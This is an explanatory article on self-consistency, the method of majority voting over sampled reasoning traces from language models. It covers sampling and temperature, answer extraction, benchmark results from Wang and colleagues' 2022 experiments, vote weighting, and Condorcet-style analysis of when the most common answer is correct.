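# Agreement among sampled reasoning traces as a filter for errors

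## How a language model produces several answers to one question

Agreement among sampled reasoning traces is a way to catch errors in the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so asking it the same question ten times may produce ten different lines of reasoning, which may end in different answers. A trace is one such line of reasoning and its final answer. The simplest method that relies on agreement, self-consistency, collects several traces from one model and returns the most frequent final answer. It needs no answer key or second model. It relies on correct traces reaching the same answer while mistaken ones reach many different answers, and how often this happens varies with the model and the question.

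### Next words and chance

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end.

If the text so far ends with "45 − 20 =", a model might give "25" a probability of 80 percent, "35" 15 percent and "20" 5 percent. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so it produces the same text on every run, unless small numerical differences from hardware and software change the result. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "35" would turn up in about 15 of every 100 draws.

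The temperature setting controls how far sampling strays from the most probable token. The model's raw output is a score u for each token, and Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the conversion into probabilities at temperature T as

p_i = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that may come next. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities in the example as they are. At 0.7 they become roughly 90, 8 and 2 percent, and at 2 they become 59, 26 and 15 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before the draw. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled from Google's PaLM-540B model at temperature 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

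A trace contains hundreds of sampled tokens. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), small models wrote about 300 tokens per trace on school word problems. Each sampled token alters the text on which all later ones depend, so an early token can commit the trace to one solution method, and a wrong digit can carry through to the end.

### Reasoning written out in steps

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The steps help with hard questions, and they also create the variety that voting needs, because two traces can diverge at many points. Wang and colleagues saw smaller gains from voting when the model wrote only equations, which they attributed to the shorter traces.

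One of their examples concerns a cyclist, Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile ride, once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, leaving out the 15 miles after the second stop. Some sampled traces reached the correct answer, 25. In the table below, the two traces that end in 25 are condensed from real samples, and the one that ends in 35 is an invented example of an arithmetic slip.

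| Route | Working | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Take both end stretches off the total | 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 | 25 |
| Locate the second stop, then subtract the first | 60 − 15 = 45; 45 − 20 = 25 | 25 |
| Locate the second stop, then slip | 60 − 15 = 45; 45 − 20 = 35 | 35 |

A vote among these three answers gives 25. Another slip in the same subtraction might give 15 or 24 instead of 35, so slips tend to produce different wrong answers, each with few votes. The greedy error is different because every trace that leaves out the final 15 miles will give 40. If most traces leave them out, the vote will also give 40.

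### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

In the early work, models reasoned in steps only because researchers prompted them to. Wang and colleagues placed eight worked solutions before each arithmetic question, and the model imitated their form. Other researchers append an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", which also leaves the model itself unchanged.

Later models write out long reasoning without such a prompt because their developers trained them to. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares the objectives of pre-training and reinforcement learning. Pre-training adjusts the model to give a high probability to the token that comes next in existing text. Reinforcement learning uses text that the model itself has produced. The model writes a complete attempt, a program assigns it a reward (for mathematics, typically for a correct final answer), and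 an update raises the probability of the choices made in attempts that earned more than a baseline. Xiao and Zhu name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as products of this approach, and describe models that try different ideas, check their steps and correct mistakes within a single trace.

Reasoning models produce longer traces, so each additional vote takes more compute. A trace cut off by a length limit may also contain no answer to count. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens. Every response spent all 256 tokens on reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4 percent. Older results may also not fully carry over, because the 2022 experiments used prompted models. A model that already corrects many of its mistakes within one trace may leave fewer for a vote to remove.

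### From a trace to an answer that can be counted

Before counting answers, a program has to find the answer in each trace. This was easy for Wang and colleagues because their prompts led the models to close with "The answer is", and the parser took the first number after those words. Mirzaei's parser looks first for a boxed expression, the usual way to mark a final result in mathematical typesetting, and then for the phrase "the answer is". If it finds neither, it takes the last number in the text.

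Normalisation then removes differences of form, so that 18, $18 and 18.0 count as one answer. Formulas take more work, because a grader for competition mathematics has to recognise that 1/2 equals 0.5, or that √2 equals 2 to the power 1/2, and it cannot do this by matching characters. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, converts each answer from typesetting code into an algebraic expression and checks whether it equals the official answer. A language model also grades the answers, and people inspect the cases where the two methods disagree.

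The choice of extraction rule can matter more than the choice of model. Verma scored one set of Qwen3-8B outputs on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, under three plausible rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37 percent accuracy, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87 percent. A looser search for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equals sign gave 54.59 percent, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Verma measured grading rather than voting, but voting has the same problem. If the program treats "25", "25 miles" and "25.0" as three answers, traces that agree will split their votes, and a repeated mistake can win.

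### Open answers and fixed options

Most of the evidence on agreement comes from a few public tests, which differ in difficulty and in whether the model must produce an answer or choose one from a list.

| Test | Content | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | About 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them reserved for testing | Open: a whole number |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from mathematics competitions | Open: a number or formula |
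| AIME | An American invitational competition for school students, 30 problems a year | Open: a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| OlympiadBench | 8,476 olympiad problems in mathematics and physics, more than half with images | Open: mostly a number or formula |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions | Fixed: four options |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning questions across many subjects | Fixed: up to ten options |

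Two traces that guess blindly will give the same answer one time in four on GPQA Diamond, one time in ten on an MMLU-Pro question with ten options, and one time in a thousand on AIME. Real errors are not blind guesses, and several traces can share a misreading on any test. But accidental agreement is far more common on multiple-choice questions, so three matching answers to an AIME problem are better evidence of correctness than three matching letters.

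Published results do not always make clear whether the model was given answer options. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) describes grading GPQA by matching the chosen letter, but its case study of GPQA errors compares written answers, such as 1900 kJ/mol against an official 11.44 kJ/g. At least some of the questions seem to have been asked without options, which would make them harder and make Liu's GPQA scores difficult to compare with ordinary multiple-choice results.

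### The selection problem

Some tasks can be checked automatically. A proof assistant accepts or rejects a formal proof, and unit tests run code, so a user can keep sampling until an output passes. A word problem has no such checker, so the user has many traces with several different answers and no indication of which is right.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, the larger dataset that MATH-500 comes from. At least one sample was correct for 82.9 percent of the problems with 100 samples and for 98.44 percent with 10,000. They also tried three ways of picking a single answer, including a majority vote and a separate scoring model. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of them was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. Drawing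 more samples turns up rare correct answers, but a majority vote does not select an answer that appears in only a few samples.

On GSM8K, at least, the high figures reflect mostly valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 traces in which the same model had reached the official answer, and found the reasoning valid in more than 90 percent of them. Even on problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, 11 of 15 traces were sound, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong.

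Researchers measure selection methods against an oracle selector, which picks a correct answer whenever the samples include one. It can't be used in practice because it needs the answer key, but its score is the upper limit for any method that chooses among the same samples. Liu drew 12 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The oracle scored 17 and a majority vote scored 11, so the vote chose a wrong answer on six problems where at least one sample was correct. The limit is less informative on multiple-choice tests, because an oracle can score well even if the model guesses at random. Twelve random guesses among four options include the right one about 97 percent of the time.

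Agreement takes less computation than any other way to approach the oracle's score, because it needs only the samples and compares only their final answers, not their reasoning. Other methods try to judge each solution on its merits. One of these is a trained verifier, a network that learns from solutions already marked right or wrong. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues generated many candidate solutions to each problem and returned the one their verifier ranked highest. This procedure is now called Best-of-N.

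A reward model is a network trained to score text. An outcome reward model scores only the result of a solution, while a process reward model scores every step. Xiao and Zhu illustrate the difference with a bogus solution to 2x + 4 = 10, which halves 10 to get 5, then subtracts 2 to get the correct answer, x = 3. An outcome reward model may score this solution highly, while a process reward model can detect the faulty steps. Counting final answers has the same weakness as scoring outcomes. But reward models need annotated training data, and Liu reports that they transfer poorly to subjects outside that data.

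A model can also grade its own samples without extra training. Mirzaei tested this on 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. Each model wrote eight solutions and picked the best, and Mirzaei compared its pick with the most common answer among the eight. On MATH-500, the most common answer was right more often for the models with 1.5 billion parameters (58.0 percent against 46.7) and 3 billion (69.3 against 52.0). At 7 billion, the difference (72.7 against 71.3) was too small to distinguish from chance. Self-grading did worse partly because the smallest model chose whichever solution came first about three-quarters of the time.

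Using a larger model does not seem to be enough to beat a majority vote, however. Liu had the much larger Qwen3-235B score each of its 12 candidates separately from 0 to 10, which removes the effect of candidate order. Selecting by those scores did worse than a majority vote on five of seven benchmarks, tied on one, and did better by a tenth of a point on MMLU-Pro.

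## Majority voting over final answers

Later methods all start from the plain vote that Wang and colleagues, a team at Google Research, described in March 2022 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. In their notation, a user samples m traces, trace i consists of a reasoning text r_i and an answer a_i, and the method returns

arg max_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

where i runs from 1 to m. The term 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if trace i ended in the answer a and 0 if it did not, so the sum is the number of votes for a, and "arg max" picks the answer with the largest sum. The reasoning r_i does not appear in the formula. Researchers call this a majority vote, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer and may have fewer than half.

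### A small tally

Denny Zhou, one of the paper's co-authors, illustrates the count with a GSM8K problem in *LLM Reasoning*, a Stanford lecture (Zhou, 2025). Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each, and the task is to find her daily income. Three sampled traces end in 18, 26 and 18, so the method returns 18. The two traces that end in 18 count as agreeing even though one subtracts both amounts at once and the other subtracts them one at a time.

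An invented tally of ten traces for the same problem shows how an answer can win without a majority.

| Final answer | How a trace might reach it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 4 |
| 26 | Leaves out the baking: (16 − 3) × 2 | 2 |
| 24 | Leaves out breakfast: (16 − 4) × 2 | 1 |
| 32 | Sells every egg: 16 × 2 | 1 |
| 14 | Sells the eggs she uses: (3 + 4) × 2 | 1 |
| 9 | Stops before multiplying by the price | 1 |

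Six of the ten traces are wrong, but the vote still selects 18 because the wrong answers differ from one another. The agreement rate, the share of traces that give the most frequent answer, is 40 percent.

Discarding the reasoning also gives a full vote to traces with false reasoning. One question in Wang and colleagues' examples asks in which month Florida receives the most energy from sunlight. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B answered December, on the grounds that the Earth is closest to the Sun then. The majority vote gave the correct answer, June, but one sampled trace that chose June placed the Earth closest to the Sun on June 21, and another placed Florida closest to it during June. The Earth is closest in January, and June is sunny in Florida because the northern hemisphere tilts towards the Sun.

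### Marginalising out the reasoning

Wang and colleagues describe the vote as marginalising out the reasoning paths. To marginalise out a quantity is to add up the probabilities of all its possible values until it no longer matters which one occurred. Here the quantity is the reasoning, and the sum is

P(a | question) = Σ_r P(r, a | question)

where r runs over every reasoning text that the model could write. The result is the probability that the model ends in the answer a by any route. These probabilities, taken together for all possible answers, form the model's answer distribution for the question.

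Suppose that a model could write only five traces about Henry's bicycle ride, the problem from the previous section whose correct answer is 25.

| Trace | Probability | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40 |
| B | 25% | 25 |
| C | 20% | 25 |
| D | 15% | 35 |
| E | 10% | 15 |

A search for the most probable single text would return trace A, which ends in 40. But the model's most probable answer is 25, with a probability of 45 percent, because B and C both lead there. Zhou (2024) used this mismatch to motivate the method in an earlier talk, *LLM Reasoning*, noting that the answer in the greedy output need not be the model's most likely answer.

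A model can write too many texts to compute the sum directly, so it is estimated by sampling. If the model has a 45 percent chance of ending in 25, about 18 of 40 sampled traces will end in 25. The estimate applies to the chosen sampling settings, and a different temperature can change the answer probabilities and sometimes the winning answer.

In the 2025 lecture, Zhou asks whether it would still make sense to sample several times if the model answered directly, with no intermediate steps. Marginalisation suggests it would not, because there would be no reasoning to sum over, and for a short answer the software can read the probabilities off the model's output in a single run. Zhou also asks about prompting the model to write several answers in one response and taking the most common. That would break the estimate, because each answer would depend on the earlier ones instead of being an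 independent draw.

### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested four models without training or adjusting them. They used Google's UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B and PaLM-540B, where the number gives the billions of parameters, and two versions of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002. They sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at temperature 0.5 for UL2 and LaMDA, and from all tokens at temperature 0.7 for GPT-3. They drew 40 traces per question and took the majority answer, then repeated this ten times and averaged the accuracies. The standard deviation across the ten runs was at most half a percentage point on every test.

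The baseline was a single greedy trace from the same prompt. The vote used about 40 times as much text, so the comparison does not hold computation equal. However, the authors noted that 5 or 10 traces gave most of the gain.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the greedy baseline before the arrow and majority voting after it. AQuA contains algebra questions with five options, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In the letter task, the model joins the last letters of four words. In the coin task, it works out whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone.

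| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA | Letters | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 50.4 → 50.5 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 8.2 → 8.2 | 72.4 → 73.5 |
| GPT-3 (001) | 14.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 56.7 → 61.7 | 7.8 → 10.0 | 71.4 → 75.9 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 65.8 → 70.8 | 88.2 → 91.2 |
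| GPT-3 (002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 70.4 → 73.4 | 99.0 → 99.5 |

The best earlier result on GSM8K was 55 percent, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained on thousands of worked solutions and paired with a verifier of the same size. PaLM-540B beat it by almost 20 points using eight examples in the prompt and a majority vote over its sampled answers.

Voting also helped when the prompt changed. With no worked examples, only an instruction to reason in steps, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0 to 69.2 percent, a larger gain than it produced with examples. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the examples' reasoning with random ones, LaMDA's greedy accuracy fell from 17.1 to 14.9 percent, and voting raised it to 23.4. Step-by-step reasoning had made PaLM worse on some language tasks, including e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence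 follows from another. PaLM's accuracy there was 85.8 percent when it answered directly, 81.0 with a greedy chain of thought, and 88.4 with a vote.

### What a vote can recover

The first column of results shows that voting can help a model that is nearly always wrong. UL2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 4.1 to 7.3 percent, or about 42 more correct answers among the 1,319 test problems. On those problems the greedy trace was wrong, but the correct answer got more votes than any other. This can happen even when most traces fail, as in the tally above, because a wrong whole number can take many values and the errors scatter. Scattering is the likely explanation for UL2's gain, but Wang and colleagues did not publish the spread of its wrong answers.

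The coin task fits the same explanation. It has only two possible answers, so all wrong traces agree with one another, and the correct answer needs more than half the votes. UL2 was at chance and stayed there with a vote over 40 samples. PaLM gained more than six points from voting on StrategyQA, which also has two possible answers. Voting can therefore help on yes-or-no questions, but only on those the model is already more likely to get right than wrong.

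A vote also can't return an answer that no trace reached. UL2 scored 0.0 on the letter task before and after voting, and LaMDA stayed at 8.2. UL2 may still have written some correct answers that lost the vote, since Wang and colleagues do not report how many of its individual samples were right. The prompts in this task showed lists of two words, and the test used lists of four. Zhou lists failure on lists longer than those in the examples as a known weakness of chain-of-thought prompting. The remedy in the talk is a prompt that splits the problem into smaller ones and solves them in order. That changes which answers the model produces, which no rule for choosing among the samples can do.

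### Searching for the most probable text

Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives to greedy decoding that search for higher-probability text, and both did worse than majority voting. One, sample-and-rank, draws the same number of traces as the vote but returns the answer of the single most probable trace. On GPT-3 (001), it improved as the number of samples grew, but by much less than the vote did.

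Beam search builds several texts in parallel and at each step keeps the most probable ones. The team ran it on UL2 with up to 40 texts, or beams. On AQuA, the answer in the top beam became less accurate as the number of beams increased.

| Method on AQuA, UL2-20B | 1 text | 5 texts | 40 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, answer of the top beam | 23.6 | 19.3 | 10.2 |
| Vote over the beams | 23.6 | 19.8 | 24.2 |
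| Vote over sampled traces | 19.7 | 24.9 | 26.9 |

With 40 beams, accuracy was about half what blind guessing among five options would give. Voting over the beams recovered the loss but gained little more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the low diversity of beam search, which tends to keep close variants of the same text. The bottom row also shows that one sampled trace is less accurate than the greedy trace, at 19.7 against 23.6. The vote has to make up for the errors that sampling introduces before it shows any gain, and on AQuA five samples were enough to do this.

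Varying the prompt can also produce different answers to vote on. On GSM8K with LaMDA, where greedy accuracy was 17.1 percent, a vote among the greedy answers to three differently written prompts reached 18.6 percent. Voting over 40 shuffled orders of the examples reached 19.2 percent, while voting over 40 traces sampled from a single prompt reached 27.7 percent. Combining prompt variation with sampling added little. With PaLM, 40 samples reached 74.4 percent from one prompt, 75.4 percent from 40 different prompts, and 73.8 percent over shuffled examples. Changing the examples evidently varies the model's solutions less often, or less usefully, than sampling does.

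### Why weighting the votes did not help

The plain count gives every trace one vote, including traces to which the model assigned a low probability. Wang and colleagues therefore tried weighting each vote by the probability of its trace. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a trace of 50 tokens has a probability of about 0.005 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003. The shorter trace would outweigh more than 190 of the longer ones. To remove this effect, they also tried a normalised weight,

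exp( (1/K) Σ_k log p(t_k) )

where K is the number of tokens in the trace and p(t_k) is the probability of the k-th token given everything before it. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or roughly the model's typical confidence per token.

The weights were combined in two ways. A weighted sum adds up the weights of all traces that give the same answer, and a weighted average divides this total by the number of those traces. The table gives accuracy for PaLM-540B on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

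| Rule for choosing the answer | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no vote | 56.5 | 79.0 |
| Plain count | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| Weighted sum, normalised | 74.1 | 80.7 |
| Weighted sum, whole-text probability | 59.9 | 76.2 |
| Weighted average, whole-text probability | 56.3 | 74.8 |
| Weighted average, normalised | 22.1 | 52.1 |

The normalised sum matched the plain count because the traces for a question had very similar normalised probabilities, so their votes had nearly equal weight. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model was poorly calibrated, meaning that the probability it gave to a solution did not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. They saw this as the reason earlier researchers had trained separate verifiers.

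Weighting votes by trace probability should also add little because sampling already draws probable traces more often. The unweighted count therefore reflects the model's probabilities, and weighting applies them a second time.

A weighted average divides an answer's total weight by the number of traces that reach it, so a single trace with a slightly higher probability per token can beat an answer that 30 traces share. On GSM8K this cut accuracy to 22.1 percent, far below greedy decoding. Any information the 40 samples held about the correct answer was in how many of them agreed. Later work has looked for weights that are more informative than the model's own probabilities, with better results in some settings.

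### The hypothesis behind the vote

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that correct reasoning traces, even when they take different routes, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect traces do. When a question has one correct answer, correct traces agree by definition once a program has normalised the answers. The hypothesis can therefore be false only if incorrect traces concentrate on one wrong answer too often.

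The hypothesis also does not guarantee that the vote is correct. Suppose that 20 percent of traces give the correct answer, 30 percent give the same wrong answer because of a shared misreading, and the other 50 percent end in wrong answers that occur once each. Correct traces always agree with each other, while two incorrect traces agree only about one time in seven, so the hypothesis holds, but the vote still returns the answer from the misreading. The experiments measured whether voting raises accuracy, as it should if the hypothesis holds and shared errors are rare enough, and on most tests it did. They did not measure agreement separately for correct and incorrect traces.

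The paper also reports a strong correlation between agreement rate and accuracy on GSM8K, where the winning answer was more often right when more traces backed it. It proposes using low agreement as a warning that the model is uncertain, which it describes as some ability to "know when it doesn't know". The spread of 40 answers therefore separated right from wrong to some degree, which the single-trace probabilities used as weights had failed to do in the same kind of model. But a correlation across one set of word problems does not establish how far to trust a given agreement rate on another test or model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) checked this directly and found no statistically reliable link between agreement and sample accuracy for the smallest GPT-4.1 model on GPQA Diamond.

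### The distance from 2022

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. OpenAI withdrew both GPT-3 versions in March 2023, according to a notice to users quoted in the company forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*. As an example of the progress since then, Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several computer proof-checkers.

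Small models now reach accuracies on GSM8K that only the largest models could reach in 2022. Mirzaei measured 70.1 percent for a single trace from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 80.9 percent for a vote among 16. PaLM-540B, with 360 times as many parameters, reached 74.4 percent with a vote among 40. The 7-billion-parameter model in the Qwen2.5 family scored 90.1 percent with a single trace and gained only 3.3 points from a vote among 16. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also found that the gains level off early on modern models.

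Traces from current models seldom disagree on problems as easy as those in GSM8K. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) sampled Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, repeatedly on 300 GSM8K problems. The traces were unanimous on 283 of them, and the most common answer was right 97 percent of the time. A vote can't change a unanimous answer, right or wrong. Epoch AI's newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the older reasoning tests as saturated, but mentions one GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro, a far stronger model, still regularly gets wrong. If most of its attempts end in the same wrong number, voting will return that number however many traces it counts.

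## When the most common answer is the right one

Voting can raise a model's accuracy on one question and lower it on another, even if a single trace is equally likely to be right on both. The outcome depends on whether the correct answer is the mode, the answer the model is most likely to give to that question. This condition comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

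The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for voters who each have the same probability p of being right, where p is greater than one half, and who are independent, so learning that one is right does not change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches 100 percent.

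If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8 percent of the time and a majority of five 68.3 percent. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) gives 92.6 percent for 51 voters and 97.9 percent for 101. The Condorcet jury theorem also implies that if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

The proof that accuracy approaches 100 percent uses the law of large numbers. As the number of voters grows, the share of correct votes settles near p, just as the share of heads in many coin tosses settles near the coin's probability of landing heads. If p is above one half, the chance that fewer than half the votes are correct therefore shrinks towards zero.

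### More than two answers

Word problems have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin extended the theorem to a plurality vote over any number of options. If the voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the probability that the correct option wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

The law of large numbers explains this result too. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. Let γ be the gap in probability between the mode and the runner-up. Once every answer's share is less than γ/2 away from its probability, the mode has the most votes, and with enough samples this is almost certain to happen.

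The vote converges to the most common answer (the mode) even when it is wrong, so the vote converges to the correct answer if and only if that answer is the mode. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes plurality voting as a "mode amplifier" for this reason. If the correct answer ties with one other for first place, the vote ends up right half the time.

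An accuracy above one half guarantees that the correct answer is the most likely one, because the wrong answers together have a probability below one half. Lower accuracy can also be enough. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, any accuracy above 1/k is sufficient, where k is the number of options. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives one half as the critical value for voting, but that threshold is specific to the two-option case.

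In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 publicly recorded answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to each MATH-500 problem. The model was right more than half of the time on only 20 percent of the problems, yet its most common answer was correct on 45 percent. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came from problems on which most traces were wrong but their answers were scattered among different values.

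### Why the gap sets the speed

The model's most likely answer can need many samples to take a reliable lead when its probability is only slightly higher than the runner-up's. Each new trace adds the gap between the two probabilities, γ, to the expected lead, so the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of samples n, while random variation in the lead grows only in proportion to √n. The number of samples needed for a reliable lead is therefore roughly proportional to 1/γ², and halving γ takes about four times as many samples.

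List and Goodin's calculations show the effect. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the correct option receives more votes than any other, counting a tie as a failure. Each row lists the correct option's probability first.

| Probability of each option (%) | Gap (points) | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51, 49 | 2 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
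| 60, 40 | 20 | 75.3 | 92.6 | 97.9 | about 100 |
| 40, 35, 25 | 5 | 41.0 | 60.5 | 69.2 | 83.4 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 10 | 51.2 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 98.0 |
| 35, 20, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 50.6 | 88.3 | 97.4 | about 100 |
| 26, 25, 25, 24 | 1 | 21.4 | 26.6 | 29.6 | 36.1 |

A vote among 51 voters who are each right 35 percent of the time is right much more often than a vote among 51 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, because the correct answer leads the most common wrong answer by 15 points in the first group and by 2 points in the second. With two options at 60 and 40 percent, a vote needs about 65 voters to be right 95 percent of the time, and at 51 and 49 percent it needs about 6,800. In the last row, the correct answer is the most common one, but a vote among 301 voters still fails almost two times in three. Few users would sample a model that many times, so a very small lead for the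 correct answer is of little practical use.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a short proof of a guarantee that covers self-consistency, and Aksu derives the same bound. If M answers are possible, a vote among n traces returns the mode with probability at least

1 − (M − 1) exp(−nγ²/2)

The derivation compares the mode with one rival answer at a time. Each trace scores +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent bounded terms falls far from its expected value. Here it implies that the total score over n traces is zero or negative with probability at most exp(−nγ²/2). Adding this bound over all M − 1 rivals gives the formula.

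The guarantee covers the worst case and is often far too pessimistic. With seven possible answers, a gap of 30 percentage points and 40 samples, its lower bound on the success rate is less than 1 percent. But if the mode has a probability of 40 percent and the other six answers have 10 percent each, the actual success rate is about 99 percent.

### Two questions with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly in 40 percent of its samples. On the first question, six different wrong answers each appear in 10 percent of samples. On the second, a single wrong answer appears in the other 60 percent. Scoring single traces gives the same expected accuracy on both questions. The table shows the percentage of votes that are right, with ties broken at random.

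| Samples per question | Errors scattered | Errors identical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 60 | 32 | 46 |
| 40 | 99 | 10 | 55 |
| Without limit | 100 | 0 | 50 |

On the second question, the correct answer needs at least three of five votes. The chances of exactly three, four and five correct traces are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so it wins about 32 percent of the time. On the first question, two correct traces can be enough. If exactly two of five are right, the other three give three different wrong answers 56 percent of the time, in which case the correct answer wins outright. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) makes the same comparison in general terms. When all the errors fall on one wrong option, a plurality vote behaves like a majority vote between two options, however many options the question has.

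On a benchmark split evenly between these two kinds of question, voting would raise accuracy from 40 towards 50 percent, even though the model gets worse on half of the questions. The average would also rise above 50 percent before falling back, because voting settles faster on the scattered questions, where the gap is 30 points, than on the others, where it is 20. Bay and Yearick offer the same explanation for experiments in which the accuracy of voting first rose and then fell as samples were added.

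Voting removes random slips, but if the most common answer is wrong, voting still selects it, and extra samples make it look more certain. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) calls this outcome a "stable hallucination."

### What "independent errors" means

Traces from one model can be fully independent and still agree on a wrong answer, so the common claim that voting works if the errors are independent is misleading for them.

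If a program samples a model several times on one question with the same prompt and settings, and the model generates each trace without access to the others, the traces are independent draws from one answer distribution. Knowing that the first trace gave 40 does not change the probability that the second will. On the question with identical errors, each trace has a 60 percent chance of giving the wrong answer. The traces agree because they all come from the model's answer distribution for that question.

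Bay and Yearick tested this with the Llama-3.2-1B record, which contains five separate sessions of 256 answers per problem. If something in a session pushed all of its answers in one direction, the success rate on a problem would vary between sessions by more than chance allows. It barely did, and the estimated correlation between traces on the same problem was 0.0007, where 0 means independence and 1 means the traces are always right or wrong together.

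Errors in different traces are correlated when results from many questions are pooled. Suppose that a model is right 90 percent of the time on easy questions and 10 percent of the time on hard ones, and that a test has equal numbers of each. A randomly chosen trace is wrong half of the time. But if one trace on a question of unknown difficulty is wrong, the question is probably hard, and a second trace on it will be wrong 82 percent of the time. The correlation is 0.64, although the traces on each question are independent. Bay and Yearick found a pooled correlation of 0.40 in the Llama-3.2-1B record and values between 0.41 and 0.61 in the data of Brown and colleagues.

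A pooled correlation, however, does not show whether voting will help. In the example of the two questions, the correlation is zero because every trace is right 40 percent of the time on either question, so one correct trace gives no information about whether the next is correct. The correlation depends only on which traces are right, but the vote also depends on whether the wrong traces give the same answer.

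### Voters with a common cause

Philosophers and political scientists had met the same problem with human juries. Jurors who never speak to each other may still hear the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causal independence, where no vote influences another, from probabilistic independence, which fails when votes have common causes. The standard solution is to assume conditional independence instead, which means that once an observer knows all the common causes, such as the evidence and the conditions in the courtroom, one juror's vote gives no further information about another's.

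Holding more facts fixed makes it more plausible that jurors vote independently, but less plausible that they are competent in every case. Jurors may be right more often than not across all trials, but they are unlikely to be in trials where the evidence is misleading. For a language model, fixing the question makes the sampled traces independent, although the most common answer to some questions will be wrong.

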